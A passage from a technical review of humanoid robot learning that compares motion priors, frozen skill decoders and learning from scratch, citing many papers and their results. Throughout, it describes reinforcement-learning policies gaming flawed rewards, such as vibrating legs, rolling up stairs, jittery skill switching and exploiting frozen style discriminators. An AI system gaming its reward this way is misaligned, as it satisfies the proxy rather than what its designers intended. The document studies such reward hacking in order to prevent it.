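| RuN's generator with ordinary tracking | 1.08 | 0.307 |
| RuN | 0.88 | 0.287 |

Humanoid-Gym, the baseline trained from scratch, followed velocity commands about 5% more accurately than RuN, but its Fréchet distance was more than four times as large. The second row is a better test of the motion data because the rest of the system stayed the same. Adding the generator with ordinary tracking gave 88% of the full system's improvement in Fréchet distance. The corrections gave the rest and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

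In another test, Li and colleagues kept the generator in the controller but removed the reward for matching its joint angles. The Fréchet distance rose to 4.06, worse than with no motion data. The policy's corrections could move the robot away from the reference motion, so natural motion depended on the reward as well as the generator.

Both methods ran on real humanoids. RuN's G1 went from standing still to running at 2.5 metres per second, with smooth changes of gait. But neither team measured naturalness on hardware.

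### Tasks that are hard to discover

Walking is easy enough to learn from reward alone, so motion data mainly changes how the walk looks. For harder tasks, the data can also help a policy find a solution. *DreamControl* (Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues, 2025) generates reference motions with a diffusion model of human motion. The model takes a text prompt, such as an instruction to pick up a bottle, and a point that a joint must reach at a given time. The team retargets the motion to a G1 robot, places the object where the hand will arrive, and trains a policy with a reward for tracking the motion and a sparse reward for completing the task.

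In simulation, the sparse reward alone produced no successes at any of 11 tasks. A hand-designed dense reward worked for pressing a button and punching a target, but it never produced a successful jump or a successful pickup from the ground. When the robot was rewarded for raising its pelvis to a target height, it stretched its knees instead of crouching to jump. DreamControl succeeded in at least 95% of attempts at every task. It did not improve on the dense reward at the tasks the dense reward had already solved. At punching, for example, DreamControl succeeded 99.7% of the time and the dense reward 100%.

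Kalaria and colleagues also showed 40 people pairs of videos from five tasks. Depending on the task, 82.5% to 95% of choices rated DreamControl as more human-like than the policy trained with the dense reward. The highest figure was for jumping, which the other policy had failed to do, so it partly reflects task failure. The ratings disagreed with the Fréchet distance in one task, picking up an object, where 85% preferred DreamControl although its distance was larger (0.320 against 0.240). Kalaria and colleagues suspect this is because the people in the recordings picked things up at waist height, while the short G1 robot often reached to shoulder height. A movement that people consider natural can therefore score worse on distance from recorded motion.

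The team ran six skills on a real G1, including opening a drawer and lifting a box with both hands. The robot located objects using only its first camera image, so the team kept the robot's legs still for most tasks that involved objects. The team reports no success rates on hardware.

Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, built a prior that can also take account of timing. Their flow-matching motion prior works as follows at each step:

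1. It takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of motion, x, and blends it with random noise: (1 − τ) × noise + τ × x.
2. A frozen model, trained on recordings, turns this blend back into clean motion.
3. The policy earns more reward the closer its own motion was to the cleaned version.

The cleaned motion keeps the general shape of the robot's movement but looks more like the recordings. For tennis, the model also receives the point where the racket should meet the ball and the time left until contact, so it turns a badly timed swing into a better timed one. The difference between the two swings lowers the reward.

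Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated G1 to return balls, using 500 strokes reconstructed from video. They compared their prior with an adversarial one and with SMP, an earlier prior based on a frozen diffusion model.

| Training reward | Balls struck | Landing error | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8% | 6.2 m | 311 |
| Adversarial prior, no ball information | 3% | 6.8 m | 9.0 |
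| Adversarial prior with ball information | 59% | 0.82 m | 5.6 |
| SMP with ball information | 80% | 0.43 m | 17.9 |
| FMP, no ball information | 7% | 6.9 m | 32.3 |
| FMP with ball information | 81% | 0.44 m | 14.5 |

The task reward is almost entirely limited to the 0.1 seconds around contact, so a tennis robot that swings at random rarely earns it. When the adversarial prior had no information about the ball, the robot moved much like the recordings but almost never hit a ball. With that information, it hit most balls, but fewer than with the other two priors, even though its motion was closer to the recordings.

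The finished policies ran on a real G1 without further training. The robot returned balls with forehands and backhands while motion-capture cameras tracked the ball, but Cheng and colleagues give no success rate for these trials.

### Style rewards as proxies

A style reward is another proxy that a policy can exploit. Cheng and colleagues tested this with two running tasks, reaching a goal and following steering commands. They froze the discriminator that had trained alongside the policy for one task and used it to train a policy for the other. For reaching a goal, the Fréchet distance rose from 1.91 to 316, higher than the 233 for policies trained with no style reward.

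This is probably because a discriminator learns to reject only the kinds of motion its own policy has produced. A new policy can move in another unnatural way and still score well. In ordinary adversarial training, the discriminator would then learn to reject that motion too. FMP's frozen model did much better, with a distance of 5.42, probably because it had learned what the recordings look like rather than how they differ from one policy's mistakes.

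A style reward also constrains only the joints it covers. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues applied the reward only to the legs while a G1 walked to a goal in various styles. The legs stayed close to the recordings, but the upper body's distance from them rose from 16.7 to 735. The robot still reached every goal. Bora's humanoid twisted its waist for a similar reason.

A policy can satisfy even a full-body style reward with a narrow set of motions, because the reward scores short movements one at a time and gives no credit for variety. A policy that repeats one recorded gait perfectly can score as well as one that uses them all. Zhang and colleagues warn of this *mode collapse* in adversarial training. FMP had the same problem in tennis, where many policies settled on the forehand and rarely played the backhand when commanded to. The problem was worse when τ was large, because the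 cleaned motion stayed close to the stroke the robot was already playing. At τ = 0.8, the imbalance was equivalent to about six clean forehands for every clean backhand, although the recordings contained 285 forehands and 215 backhands.

Splitting the data by behaviour can limit the problem. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses separate discriminators and recordings for walking and for getting up after a fall, so a robot on the floor can't earn style reward by imitating a walk.

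### Conflicts between style and task

In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of robotic legs with 12 joints to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. They used an adversarial prior, trained on recordings of human motion, only for the first three gaits. They argue that steady, repetitive gaits resemble the recordings, while running and jumping need larger and faster movements that the prior would penalise. They expect that a strong prior would turn running into something like a fast walk.

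All five gaits worked on the real robot, but this doesn't show that leaving out the prior helped. According to the abstract, selective use outperformed a uniform prior on every gait, but the paper gives no results for a uniform prior. Its main comparison is between two different tasks, goose-stepping with the prior and jumping without it. Running and jumping also followed joint trajectories the team wrote by hand, so they had another kind of reference.

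Other results suggest that the conflict depends on what the recordings contain. RuN learned from recordings of people running, and its robot ran at 2.5 metres per second. The A1 cantered because the dog in its recordings had cantered. A prior is more likely to limit a robot if the task needs a motion that is missing from the data, or one that the robot's body must perform differently from the recorded person or animal.

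### References the robot cannot follow

A reference motion can also be impossible for the robot. Bora's first leg lift was impossible because it put the centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot. With a large penalty for falling, the reward then favours the possible motion that scores closest to the reference, which can be one that keeps both feet on the floor. Bora's seven changes to reward, starting conditions and exploration could only affect which possible motion the robot learned.

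Bora corrected the reference with a short calculation. Each degree of lean in the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 9.5 millimetres, so removing the whole offset would take about 22 degrees. Bora used 20 degrees, within the joint's 27-degree limit, and turned the ankle the other way to keep the foot flat.

A policy still failed to learn the lean from reward, so Bora added the corrected reference directly to the joint targets, much as RuN does. The robot then lifts its leg even when the policy outputs zero, and the policy only has to learn corrections. The successful lift that Bora measured was in simulation and came from playing back the reference alone, without learned corrections.

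Recordings of people need checking too. Kalaria and colleagues discard generated motions that the robot could not physically perform. Cheng and colleagues kept only 56 of 312 box-carrying clips, rejecting the others for faults such as a foot hitting the box. They also had to adjust the wrist in every tennis stroke because, after retargeting, the racket did not reliably face the direction of the swing.

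## How frozen skills restrict a new task, and how a new task can exploit them

Recorded motion can improve a reward, but a policy trained on that reward still has to learn balance, stepping and coordination from scratch for every new task. Engineers can avoid this repetition by training a low-level policy on the recordings once and then freezing it, so that training on a later task changes only the commands it receives. This saves training time. It might also block some reward hacking, because the robot cannot move in ways that the frozen policy never produces.

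### From recorded motion to a frozen decoder

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, used the standard recipe to train a Unitree G1 humanoid that rallies at tennis with people. They built their system, LATENT, in four steps:

1. Five amateur players performed forehands, backhands, sideways shuffles and crossover steps in a motion-capture area of 3 by 5 metres. The team retargeted the five hours of recordings to the robot and trained a *tracker*, a policy that receives the robot's state and the next recorded pose and outputs joint targets.
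2. The team then *distilled* the tracker, which means training another network to reproduce its outputs. This network has two halves. The *encoder* compresses the state and the next recorded pose into a latent command, z, and the *decoder* turns the state and z into joint targets.
3. The team froze the decoder. It no longer needed the tracker or the encoder, because a new task comes with no recorded pose to follow.
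4. Finally, the team trained a high-level policy to return tennis balls. Fifty times a second, this policy takes in the state of the robot and the ball and outputs a latent command, which the decoder turns into joint targets.

During distillation, the new network controls the simulated robot, and the tracker supplies the correct output for every state the robot reaches. This method, called DAgger, trains the network on states that its own small errors lead to and that the tracker would have avoided.

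Training minimises the average of

L = w₁‖â − a‖² + w₂ D_KL( q(z | s, s̃) ‖ p(z | s) ),

where s is the state, s̃ is the next recorded pose, â is the tracker's output and a is the decoder's. The first term makes the decoder copy the tracker. The second is a KL penalty. It compares the encoder's distribution over commands, q, with a *prior*, p, which is a third network that predicts likely commands from the state alone. Both are normal distributions. If they have the same spread, the penalty for each number in z is

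(μ_q − μ_p)² / (2σ_p²),

where μ_q and μ_p are the two means and σ_p is the prior's standard deviation. A command one standard deviation from the prior's mean costs 0.5, and one three standard deviations away costs 4.5. The encoder therefore learns to use unusual commands only when it needs them to reproduce the tracker's output. The prior depends on the state because a robot in the middle of a swing needs very different commands from one that is shuffling sideways.

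### From motor primitives to discrete codes

The recipe goes back at least to Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018), in *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*. They trained 2,707 separate trackers for a simulated humanoid, each on a clip of two to six seconds, and compressed them all into one decoder with a 60-number command. Their prior did not depend on the state. It favoured commands that change gradually:

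z_t = 0.95 z_{t−1} + noise.

With this prior, two commands are still correlated at about 0.5 when they are 14 steps apart.

Merel and colleagues then froze the decoder and trained high-level policies on new tasks, such as running to a target that kept moving. A sparse reward was enough to train them, and the researchers judged the motion "rather humanlike", although they did not collect ratings. Policies using decoders trained with a heavier penalty for departing from the prior were less likely to fall at the start of a new task. They also learned faster and reached higher final scores than policies using a decoder trained with almost no penalty.

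*Imitate and Repurpose* (2022) applied the approach to real robots, using recordings of dog movement for ANYmal and human movement for the small humanoid OP3. According to the paper, the frozen decoder restricts the search to "mostly natural looking" behaviour.

*ASE* (2022) trained a simulated swordsman without a tracker, using about 30 minutes of recordings. The low-level policy received random commands and two rewards. One came from a discriminator that compared the motion with the recordings. The other was higher when an encoder could tell from the motion which command had produced it, so different commands had to produce different motions. Without this reward and a related diversity term, a large share of the commands made the character stand idle. Every command in ASE is a vector of length 1, a point on a sphere. If commands were unbounded, a high-level policy could choose extreme ones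 that the low-level policy had rarely seen in training, and the resulting motion might be unnatural.

*Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control* (Luo et al., 2023) introduced PULSE, which distils one general tracker into a decoder with a learned, state-dependent prior. LATENT builds on this design. *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a later version, distilled from a tracker that can perform most of the motions in the large AMASS collection. In June 2026, *AnyBody* described tracker distillation as common practice. Its version puts commands on a sphere and penalises large changes in direction between consecutive commands.

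Two other systems from 2026 change the set of commands itself. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, wanted every command to produce a usable motion. An untrained high-level policy sends more or less random commands, and a decoder like PULSE's has regions of its command space that training hardly covered. During distillation, their method also draws a random command for each state and adds the loss

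e^(−βd) × w × ‖a_random − â‖².

Here d is the distance between the random command and the encoder's command, and β sets how quickly the loss fades with distance. Nearby commands therefore have to produce similar actions. The weight w grows when a discriminator distinguishes the random command's action from the tracker's.

The team trained this decoder on about two hours of combat motion, nearly all from one kickboxer, and then sent it random commands in 1,000 simulated runs of up to 30 seconds. The simulated fighter stayed on its feet much more often with this decoder than with PULSE. With ASE it also stayed upright, but it repeated a few movements. Two simulated fighters then learned to strike and dodge by practising against each other, with a sparse reward for hits and knockouts.

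In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation*, Belli, Modugno and colleagues (2026) used discrete commands instead. A frozen encoder computes a basic command from the robot's joint and balance sensors. The high-level policy adjusts this command by adding one vector from each of eight lists of 1,024, and the decoder receives the sum. When the team switched off the lists, the simulated G1 kept its balance and wandered around, standing, walking and sometimes running. It fell almost immediately when they switched off the basic command.

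Policies for three simulated tasks used the same frozen decoder: following velocity commands, walking to a series of goals, and walking while recovering from falls. The velocity policy also ran on a real G1 without further training. The robot kept its balance while walking, sidestepping and turning, but its motion oscillated visibly, more than in simulation. Training a decoder on natural motion therefore doesn't guarantee smooth motion on hardware.

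### What freezing rules out

A policy that learns from scratch can send the motors any sequence of joint targets. The simulated A1 learned to follow speed commands by vibrating its legs because that motion was available and the reward favoured it. With a frozen decoder, training on a new task can find only motions that some sequence of commands to the decoder will produce. If no sequence makes the legs vibrate, the robot can't learn to do it, even with a badly flawed reward.

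The results in *ASE* suggest that this restriction can have a real effect. The simulated swordsman learned five tasks from simple rewards, either through the frozen skills or from scratch. The table gives the average return, scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

| Task | From scratch | Frozen skills |
|---|---|---|
| Touch a point with the sword | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Move at a target speed | 0.95 | 0.93 |
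| Move in one direction while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Go to a location | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Knock over a target | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Training from scratch achieved higher returns on four of the tasks, often through unnatural motion. In the location task, for example, the character threw itself toward the target with energetic, erratic movements. At least part of the difference in return therefore came from unwanted motions that the decoder couldn't produce. The rest may have come from useful motions that it couldn't produce either.

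Belli and colleagues measured how much a tighter restriction can reduce performance. They trained separate high-level policies with access to different numbers of lists and commanded the simulated robot to move forward at increasing speeds.

| Lists available | Speed at a command of 0.5 m/s | At 1.5 m/s | At 3.0 m/s | Fastest gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 | Standing |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.07 | Slow walk |
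| 3 | 0.37 | 1.43 | 2.88 | Fast walk |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.52 | 2.95 | Run |
| 8 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 2.87 | Run |

With one list, the robot hardly ever fell, but it also ignored the command. Five lists gave the best balance between speed and smoothness.

Two decoders can also copy the same tracker about equally well but differ in how safely a new task can use them. Belli and colleagues trained a second decoder with a more common method for learning the discrete codes. It reproduced the tracker's actions with almost the same error, but the velocity policy that used it fell in 10.2% of simulated runs, compared with 2.1% for the policy that used the original decoder. An engineer choosing a decoder should therefore test it on a new task as well as on recorded motion.

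Even a perfect decoder controls only how the robot moves. The circling bicycle would have had the same incentive to circle even if it had steered gracefully. A humanoid with natural walking skills can still walk in loops, push the table instead of the block, or wait in front of a socket if doing so increases its reward.

### Restricted policies and the unhackability theorems

Skalse and colleagues conclude that engineers who rely on optimising a reward must prevent hacking by limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A frozen decoder limits the set of policies, but how far their theorems support using one depends on what kind of set remains.

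Their first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a policy along with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards rates all policies equally or both rank them identically. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, and so do some much narrower sets, such as all policies within a small margin of the best proxy score.

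The second theorem shows that if a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy. This proxy ignores some distinctions between policies but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Suppose a robot picks one of three skills at the start of each attempt. Its owner wants it to walk to the door but cares even more that it doesn't fall.

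| Skill | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | 1 | 1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fall over | 0 | 0 |

The proxy gives standing and falling the same return. If walking, standing and falling are the only policies, the proxy is still unhackable, because the only skill it ranks above the others is also the best one. If the robot can also choose between walking and falling with equal probability, that policy has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5. Switching to it from standing still raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true return from 0.8 to 0.5, so adding this policy makes the proxy hackable.

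A continuous latent space can cause the same problem without a deliberate coin toss, because the commands between two good skills aren't necessarily safe. Between the commands for walking and falling, there may be one for a risky lurch that reaches the door half the time and has the same expected returns as the random policy.

There is also a more general reason why the second theorem doesn't carry over. From the high-level policy's side, the frozen decoder is part of the environment, and the latent commands are the actions. Training usually lets the policy send any allowed command in any state, with some randomness. In that altered environment, it can choose from all stochastic policies, which brings back the first theorem. (The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so for a robot they apply only to a version with rounded values.)

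This argument also applies to discrete codes, because the high-level policy of Belli and colleagues chooses its codes at random during training. On the finished robot, it always picks the highest-scoring code from each list. In a world with finitely many states, there would be finitely many policies of this kind, and the second theorem would apply. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's velocity reward may not be one.

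Skalse and colleagues also give examples of infinite sets that contain no open set, and hacking is avoidable for some of these sets but not for others. The theory therefore does not settle whether a given frozen decoder prevents hacking, so engineers have to test it.

### Rapid switching between skills

LATENT's recordings contain tennis strokes and footwork but don't show which movement to use when a ball arrives, so the high-level policy has to learn this from reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that without further limits, the policy can exploit the skill space. For example, it may switch back and forth between different kinds of steps as the robot runs toward a ball. The robot looks jittery but still returns the ball.

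This is possible because the decoder's training loss scores each action separately. Each command in a sequence can produce a reasonable action at that moment, even if the whole sequence resembles nothing a person did. A prior that favours gradual changes, like the one from Merel and colleagues, doesn't prevent this by itself, because a high-level policy trained later can depart from it.

*ASE* had the same jitter in 2022, although its high-level policy chose only six commands a second and its decoder had been trained to switch between skills. To counter the jitter, *ASE* froze the discriminator from the first stage of training and used it as a style reward for the new task. This is surprising, because Cheng and colleagues found that a frozen discriminator failed badly when they used it to train a policy from scratch for a different task. According to *ASE*, the frozen low-level policy largely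 prevents that failure by keeping the character away from the strange motions that would fool the discriminator. The frozen policy and the frozen discriminator may therefore work better together than separately.

LATENT limits the commands directly. Its *latent action barrier* replaces the high-level policy's output, u, with

z = μ_p(s) + λσ_p(s) × tanh(u),

where μ_p(s) and σ_p(s) are the prior's mean and standard deviation in the current state. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so each number in the command stays within λ standard deviations of its mean. If λ were 2, a number with a standard deviation of 0.1 could move by at most 0.2, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 could move by at most 1. The policy gets more freedom where the recorded skills vary and less where they don't.

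Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the barrier over 10,000 simulated trials. A return counted as successful if the ball landed within 2.5 metres of its target. In each cell below, the first figure is without the barrier and the second is with it.

| Shots | Success rate | Landing error (m) | Joint acceleration | Joint torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand | 93.1% → 96.5% | 2.17 → 1.32 | 37.6 → 25.6 | 12.5 → 7.4 |
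| Backhand | 77.0% → 82.1% | 2.21 → 1.89 | 31.8 → 27.8 | 12.1 → 7.7 |
| Forecourt | 84.7% → 86.4% | 1.96 → 1.73 | 30.6 → 25.5 | 10.9 → 7.5 |
| Backcourt | 87.4% → 89.8% | 2.05 → 1.55 | 32.1 → 27.2 | 13.6 → 7.6 |

The barrier cut average torque by 32% to 44% and joint acceleration by 13% to 32%. Success rose by only two to five percentage points, so someone who looked at success alone could easily have missed the jitter. The team measures naturalness by low acceleration, which captures jitter but not whether people would find the strokes natural.

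These figures also suggest that the jittery policy did not earn the highest reward possible. Training without the barrier allowed every command that the barrier allowed, so it could have found the smoother policy, which returned more balls with less torque. Instead, it probably got stuck in a poor solution. If so, the barrier helped mainly by narrowing the search, and a designer could not assume that longer training without it would make the jitter worse.

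The barrier limits how far a command can be from the prior's mean but not how quickly the command can change, so a policy could still jump from one edge of the allowed range to the other within a fiftieth of a second. LATENT's reward discourages this with separate penalties on sudden changes in the joint targets.

LATENT's reward has 25 hand-set terms. Three describe the task: approaching the ball, hitting it and landing it near the target. Another 17 regulate the robot's motion and its shots, including torque, self-collisions, racket speed and whether the pelvis faces forward. The last five penalise failures such as falling, hitting the net or playing a stroke in the wrong style. ANYmal learned to walk from scratch with nine terms. Tennis is much harder than walking, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but frozen skills clearly didn't make reward design unnecessary for LATENT.

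Some of the terms are there because the team deliberately left the racket wrist outside the frozen skills. Motion capture did not record the players' wrists precisely enough for tennis, so the high-level policy controls the racket wrist directly. To prepare the decoder for this, the team disturbed that wrist at random during both tracking and distillation. When the decoder controlled the wrist as well, forehand success fell from 96.5% to 82.4%. Because the frozen skills do not constrain the wrist, four penalties cover its corrections, torque and smoothness.

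The comparison with other methods gives some evidence on whether reusing skills helps beyond using motion data. In simulated forehands, an adversarial motion prior succeeded 41% of the time, ASE 63% and PULSE 72%. The adversarial prior and ASE both learn from recordings through a discriminator, but only ASE also freezes a set of skills. ASE's higher score suggests that freezing skills helped, though the methods also differ in other ways, and the LATENT team ran all of these baselines itself. PPO with no motion data never learned the task.

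On the real G1, LATENT succeeded with 91% of forehands and 78% of backhands in rallies with people, which is consistent with 17 successful returns out of 20. The standard was looser than in simulation, because the ball only had to land inside the opponent's court. A motion-capture system tracked both the robot and the ball. The real-world comparisons varied the training conditions for the ball but all kept the barrier, so the evidence that the barrier reduces jitter comes only from simulation.

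### Driving a frozen controller beyond its training

A frozen decoder could also fail to confine a robot in a more basic way, by producing behaviour that its training never included. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) tried to get such behaviour from BFM-Zero, a frozen controller for the G1 that had never trained with objects. They looked for commands that would make a simulated robot climb over a hurdle, lift a shutter and pass under it, or carry a cube to a door and use it to press down the handle.

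BFM-Zero takes a command of 256 numbers and outputs targets for 29 joints. With far more numbers in the command than joints to control, a frozen decoder doesn't necessarily restrict motion by offering fewer controls. What matters is how strongly the joints respond. The controller's *Jacobian*, J, is a table of 29 × 256 numbers that gives the change in each joint target for a small change in each number of the command. To obtain a desired change Δu in the joint targets, the method changes the command by

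Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + δ²I)⁻¹ Δu.

I is the identity matrix, and δ prevents enormous changes to the command where the joints barely respond. If the response in some direction has strength k, the method achieves a fraction k²/(k² + δ²) of the requested change. This is 99% when k is ten times δ, and 1% when k is a tenth of δ. The controller still resists some movements, to a degree that depends on the ratio of k to δ.

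At each decision, the method converts 1,024 possible changes to the joint targets into commands and simulates each command for 0.8 seconds. It scores the results by physical effects, such as the height of the shutter, then carries out the best command for 0.4 seconds before deciding again. The controller's weights never change.

Swaminathan and colleagues compared this with searching the 256 command numbers directly and with adding corrections to the controller's joint targets. The first three columns show how many of ten runs completed each task. The last column shows results with retries allowed and the physics randomized.

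| What the search changes | Hurdle | Shutter | Cube and door | All tasks, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, through the Jacobian | 3 | 7 | 10 | 30 of 30 |
| Commands, directly | 1 | 0 | 6 | 22 of 30 |
| Joint targets | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 30 |

The second row matters most for confinement, because an ordinary high-level policy also chooses commands without using the Jacobian. Even direct search often found behaviour outside the controller's training, although it needed retries to be reliable. An engineer therefore can't assume that a robot with frozen walking and reaching skills will only walk and reach, since it may learn to move a door if it is rewarded for doing so.

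The frozen controller still preserved much of the motion's quality. When the search could correct the joint targets directly, its best attempt had the robot crawl under the shutter on its torso and never stand up again. Swaminathan and colleagues also compared 65 steps of the tasks that both this search and the Jacobian method completed.

| Median over 65 steps | Commands, through the Jacobian | Joint targets |
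|---|---|---|
| Mechanical power (W/kg) | 1.59 | 2.61 |
| Joint jerk (rad/s³) | 782 | 1,660 |
| Share of time at a motor's torque limit | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Foot slip under load (m/s) | 0.020 | 0.112 |

BFM-Zero's motion discriminator also rated the Jacobian method's motion as more human-like in 57 of the 65 steps. The controller therefore constrained the robot's movements much more than their effects on its surroundings.

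These results all come from simulation, and the search requires exact object positions and contact forces that a real robot wouldn't have. Engineers could still use the search to produce training data. The team took one of the method's climbs onto a 0.75-metre table and trained an ordinary policy to follow it, using only sensors that a real G1 could carry. That policy succeeded in 96% of randomized simulated trials.

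The scores for the physical effects also had loopholes. The team wrote the score definitions with help from a language model, watched the resulting attempts, and revised any definition that allowed an unintended solution. This took less than five hours per task, and all the methods then used the same final definitions.

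## Studies comparing reused skills with learning from scratch

Frozen skills rule out some bad motions, but they don't guarantee that a robot will move better than one that learns from scratch. Two simulation studies gave both kinds of robot the same body and tasks and asked people to compare the motion. People strongly preferred the controllers that reused skills, although in one study those controllers earned much less reward. Both studies gave recordings of human motion only to the controllers that reused skills, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reuse.

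### A frozen tracker that walks upstairs

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) introduced Puppeteer, a two-level system for a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. The low level is a tracker trained to follow 836 clips of recorded human motion. The high-level policy uses a small camera image to set target positions for the head, hands and feet, which it passes to the tracker as 15 numbers. The frozen tracker converts these into joint actions.

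Both levels use TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns to predict the effects of actions and uses those predictions to plan a few steps ahead. The baseline also uses TD-MPC2, but it controls all 56 joints directly and learns each task from scratch. The researchers used the same settings for both wherever they could, so the comparison is better controlled than most.

In five of the eight tasks, the humanoid used its camera to run along a corridor, jump hurdles and gaps, get around walls or climb stairs, and its reward was proportional to its forward speed. The other three tasks were standing, walking and running without a camera. An attempt lasted up to 500 steps and ended early if anything except a foot touched the floor. The researchers found that the behaviour of the baseline, TD-MPC2, became highly unrealistic without this early ending, so the baseline already had some protection against bad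 motion.

After 3 million training steps on each task, Puppeteer and TD-MPC2 earned similar returns on seven of the eight tasks. TD-MPC2 earned more on the stairs because it had learned to roll up them faster than Puppeteer could walk. The researchers call this reward hacking, and it meets the usual test for a flawed reward because walking, the intended behaviour, scored lower than rolling. The rule about touching the floor did not stop the rolling, perhaps because the stairs did not count as floor.

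The researchers then showed 46 students pairs of ten-second clips from the five camera tasks and asked which motion looked more natural and human-like. Each student judged two pairs per task, in random order.

| Task | Puppeteer more natural | Equal | TD-MPC2 more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Hurdles | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls | 89 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaps | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs | 86 | 5 | 1 |
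| All | 449 (97.6%) | 9 (2.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

These counts show a slightly weaker preference on the stairs than on any other task, although the paper's main text describes it as especially strong there. The results for hurdles and gaps are more informative, because the two methods earned similar returns on those tasks, yet every answer favoured Puppeteer. A natural run earned about as much reward as an unnatural one, so Puppeteer lost almost no return by running naturally.

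The 460 answers concern only ten pairs of clips, so they are strong evidence about those clips but weaker evidence about the methods in general. The researchers also measured torso height and how long attempts lasted, but only on the hurdles task. At the end of training, Puppeteer's torso was 96 cm above the ground on average, against 85.9 cm for TD-MPC2. Over the whole of training, Puppeteer's attempts lasted 100.6 steps on average, against 70.7 for TD-MPC2. Puppeteer therefore stood taller and stayed up longer, but a robot could do both and still move oddly. The study did not report torques or joint speeds, so its results don't show whether a real robot could perform either motion.

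Counting only the steps spent on each task also understates how much training Puppeteer needs. Before it could start on the first task, its tracker had to be trained for 10 million steps, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. Spread over eight tasks, that adds a day and a half per task, but the extra training would be harder to justify for a team with only one task.

### A pretrained controller for 95 tasks

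In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used a method called FB-CPR to train one policy that takes a command z, a vector of up to a few hundred numbers. For a new task, a short calculation converts the reward into a command, and the policy follows it without further training.

The calculation relies on two networks, F and B, which learn to predict where the policy will go. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how often the robot will visit state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows command z, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying the reward in each state by this estimate and adding up the results gives the expected return. For a reward function r, it is approximately

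F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = (1/n) Σ r(sᵢ)B(sᵢ)

and s₁ to sₙ are states stored during training. Under any command z, the policy learns to choose actions that make F(s, a, z)·z large. Sending it z_r as the command therefore makes it pursue the reward r. To reach a pose g, the command is simply B(g).

Nothing in these formulas favours human motion. Tirinzoni and colleagues added a discriminator, which compares the policy's motion with 8,902 recordings lasting about 29 hours in total. The policy trains to maximise

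F(s, a, z)·z + αQ(s, a, z),

where Q is the expected sum of future rewards from the discriminator and α sets how much they count. The discriminator also sees the command, so it can check whether the policy reproduces the particular recording that belongs to that command.

The researchers compared FB-CPR with TD3, which learned from scratch for each of 45 reward functions and 50 target poses, without recordings. They then showed 50 people clips of both methods on every task, without saying which was which. The TD3 clips came from the best of three runs.

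| | 45 reward tasks | 50 target poses |
|---|---|---|
| FB-CPR's score | 61% of TD3's return | Reached in 48% of attempts |
| TD3's score | 100% | Reached in 98% of attempts |
| FB-CPR more human-like | 83% | 69% |
| TD3 more human-like | 4% | 6% |
| Success as judged by raters | Similar | TD3 higher |

On the reward tasks, FB-CPR earned 39% less reward than TD3, but human raters judged that it did what the task described about as often as TD3 did. Much of TD3's extra reward therefore came from differences that mattered little to the raters, and comparing returns alone would have badly overestimated its advantage.

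On the target poses, FB-CPR did worse than TD3 by both the automatic measure and the raters' judgments, although the raters scored FB-CPR somewhat higher than the automatic measure did and TD3 lower. A sentence in the paper's appendix gives FB-CPR the higher success rate on poses, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. FB-CPR reached a T-pose and a medium crouch every time, but it never reached any of the seven lying and sitting poses, all of which TD3 reached every time. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the method struggles with tasks far from its recordings, including movements on the ground.

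FB-CPR's performance relative to TD3 also varied widely across the reward tasks. It slightly outscored TD3 at standing with both hands low, but earned 3% and 1% of TD3's return in two tasks that rewarded rotation. Enlarging the network from 25 million to 288 million parameters raised FB-CPR's average to 72% of TD3's return and the share of poses it reached to 66%, so the recordings weren't the only limit on the smaller version.

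Some of FB-CPR's remaining loss in reward may come from skipping task training. Puppeteer trained a new high-level policy for each task, and on nearly all tasks it matched the returns of the from-scratch method it was compared with. A high-level policy that learned to vary FB-CPR's commands might therefore recover some of the missing reward, though this evidence is only suggestive because the tasks and robots were different.

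The recordings helped most when the reward specified very little about how to move. One reward for running gave 1 point whenever the robot's horizontal speed was above about 1.4 metres per second, in any direction. TD3 learned to earn it by moving in a completely unnatural way. FB-CPR ran forward, probably because most people in the recordings ran forward.

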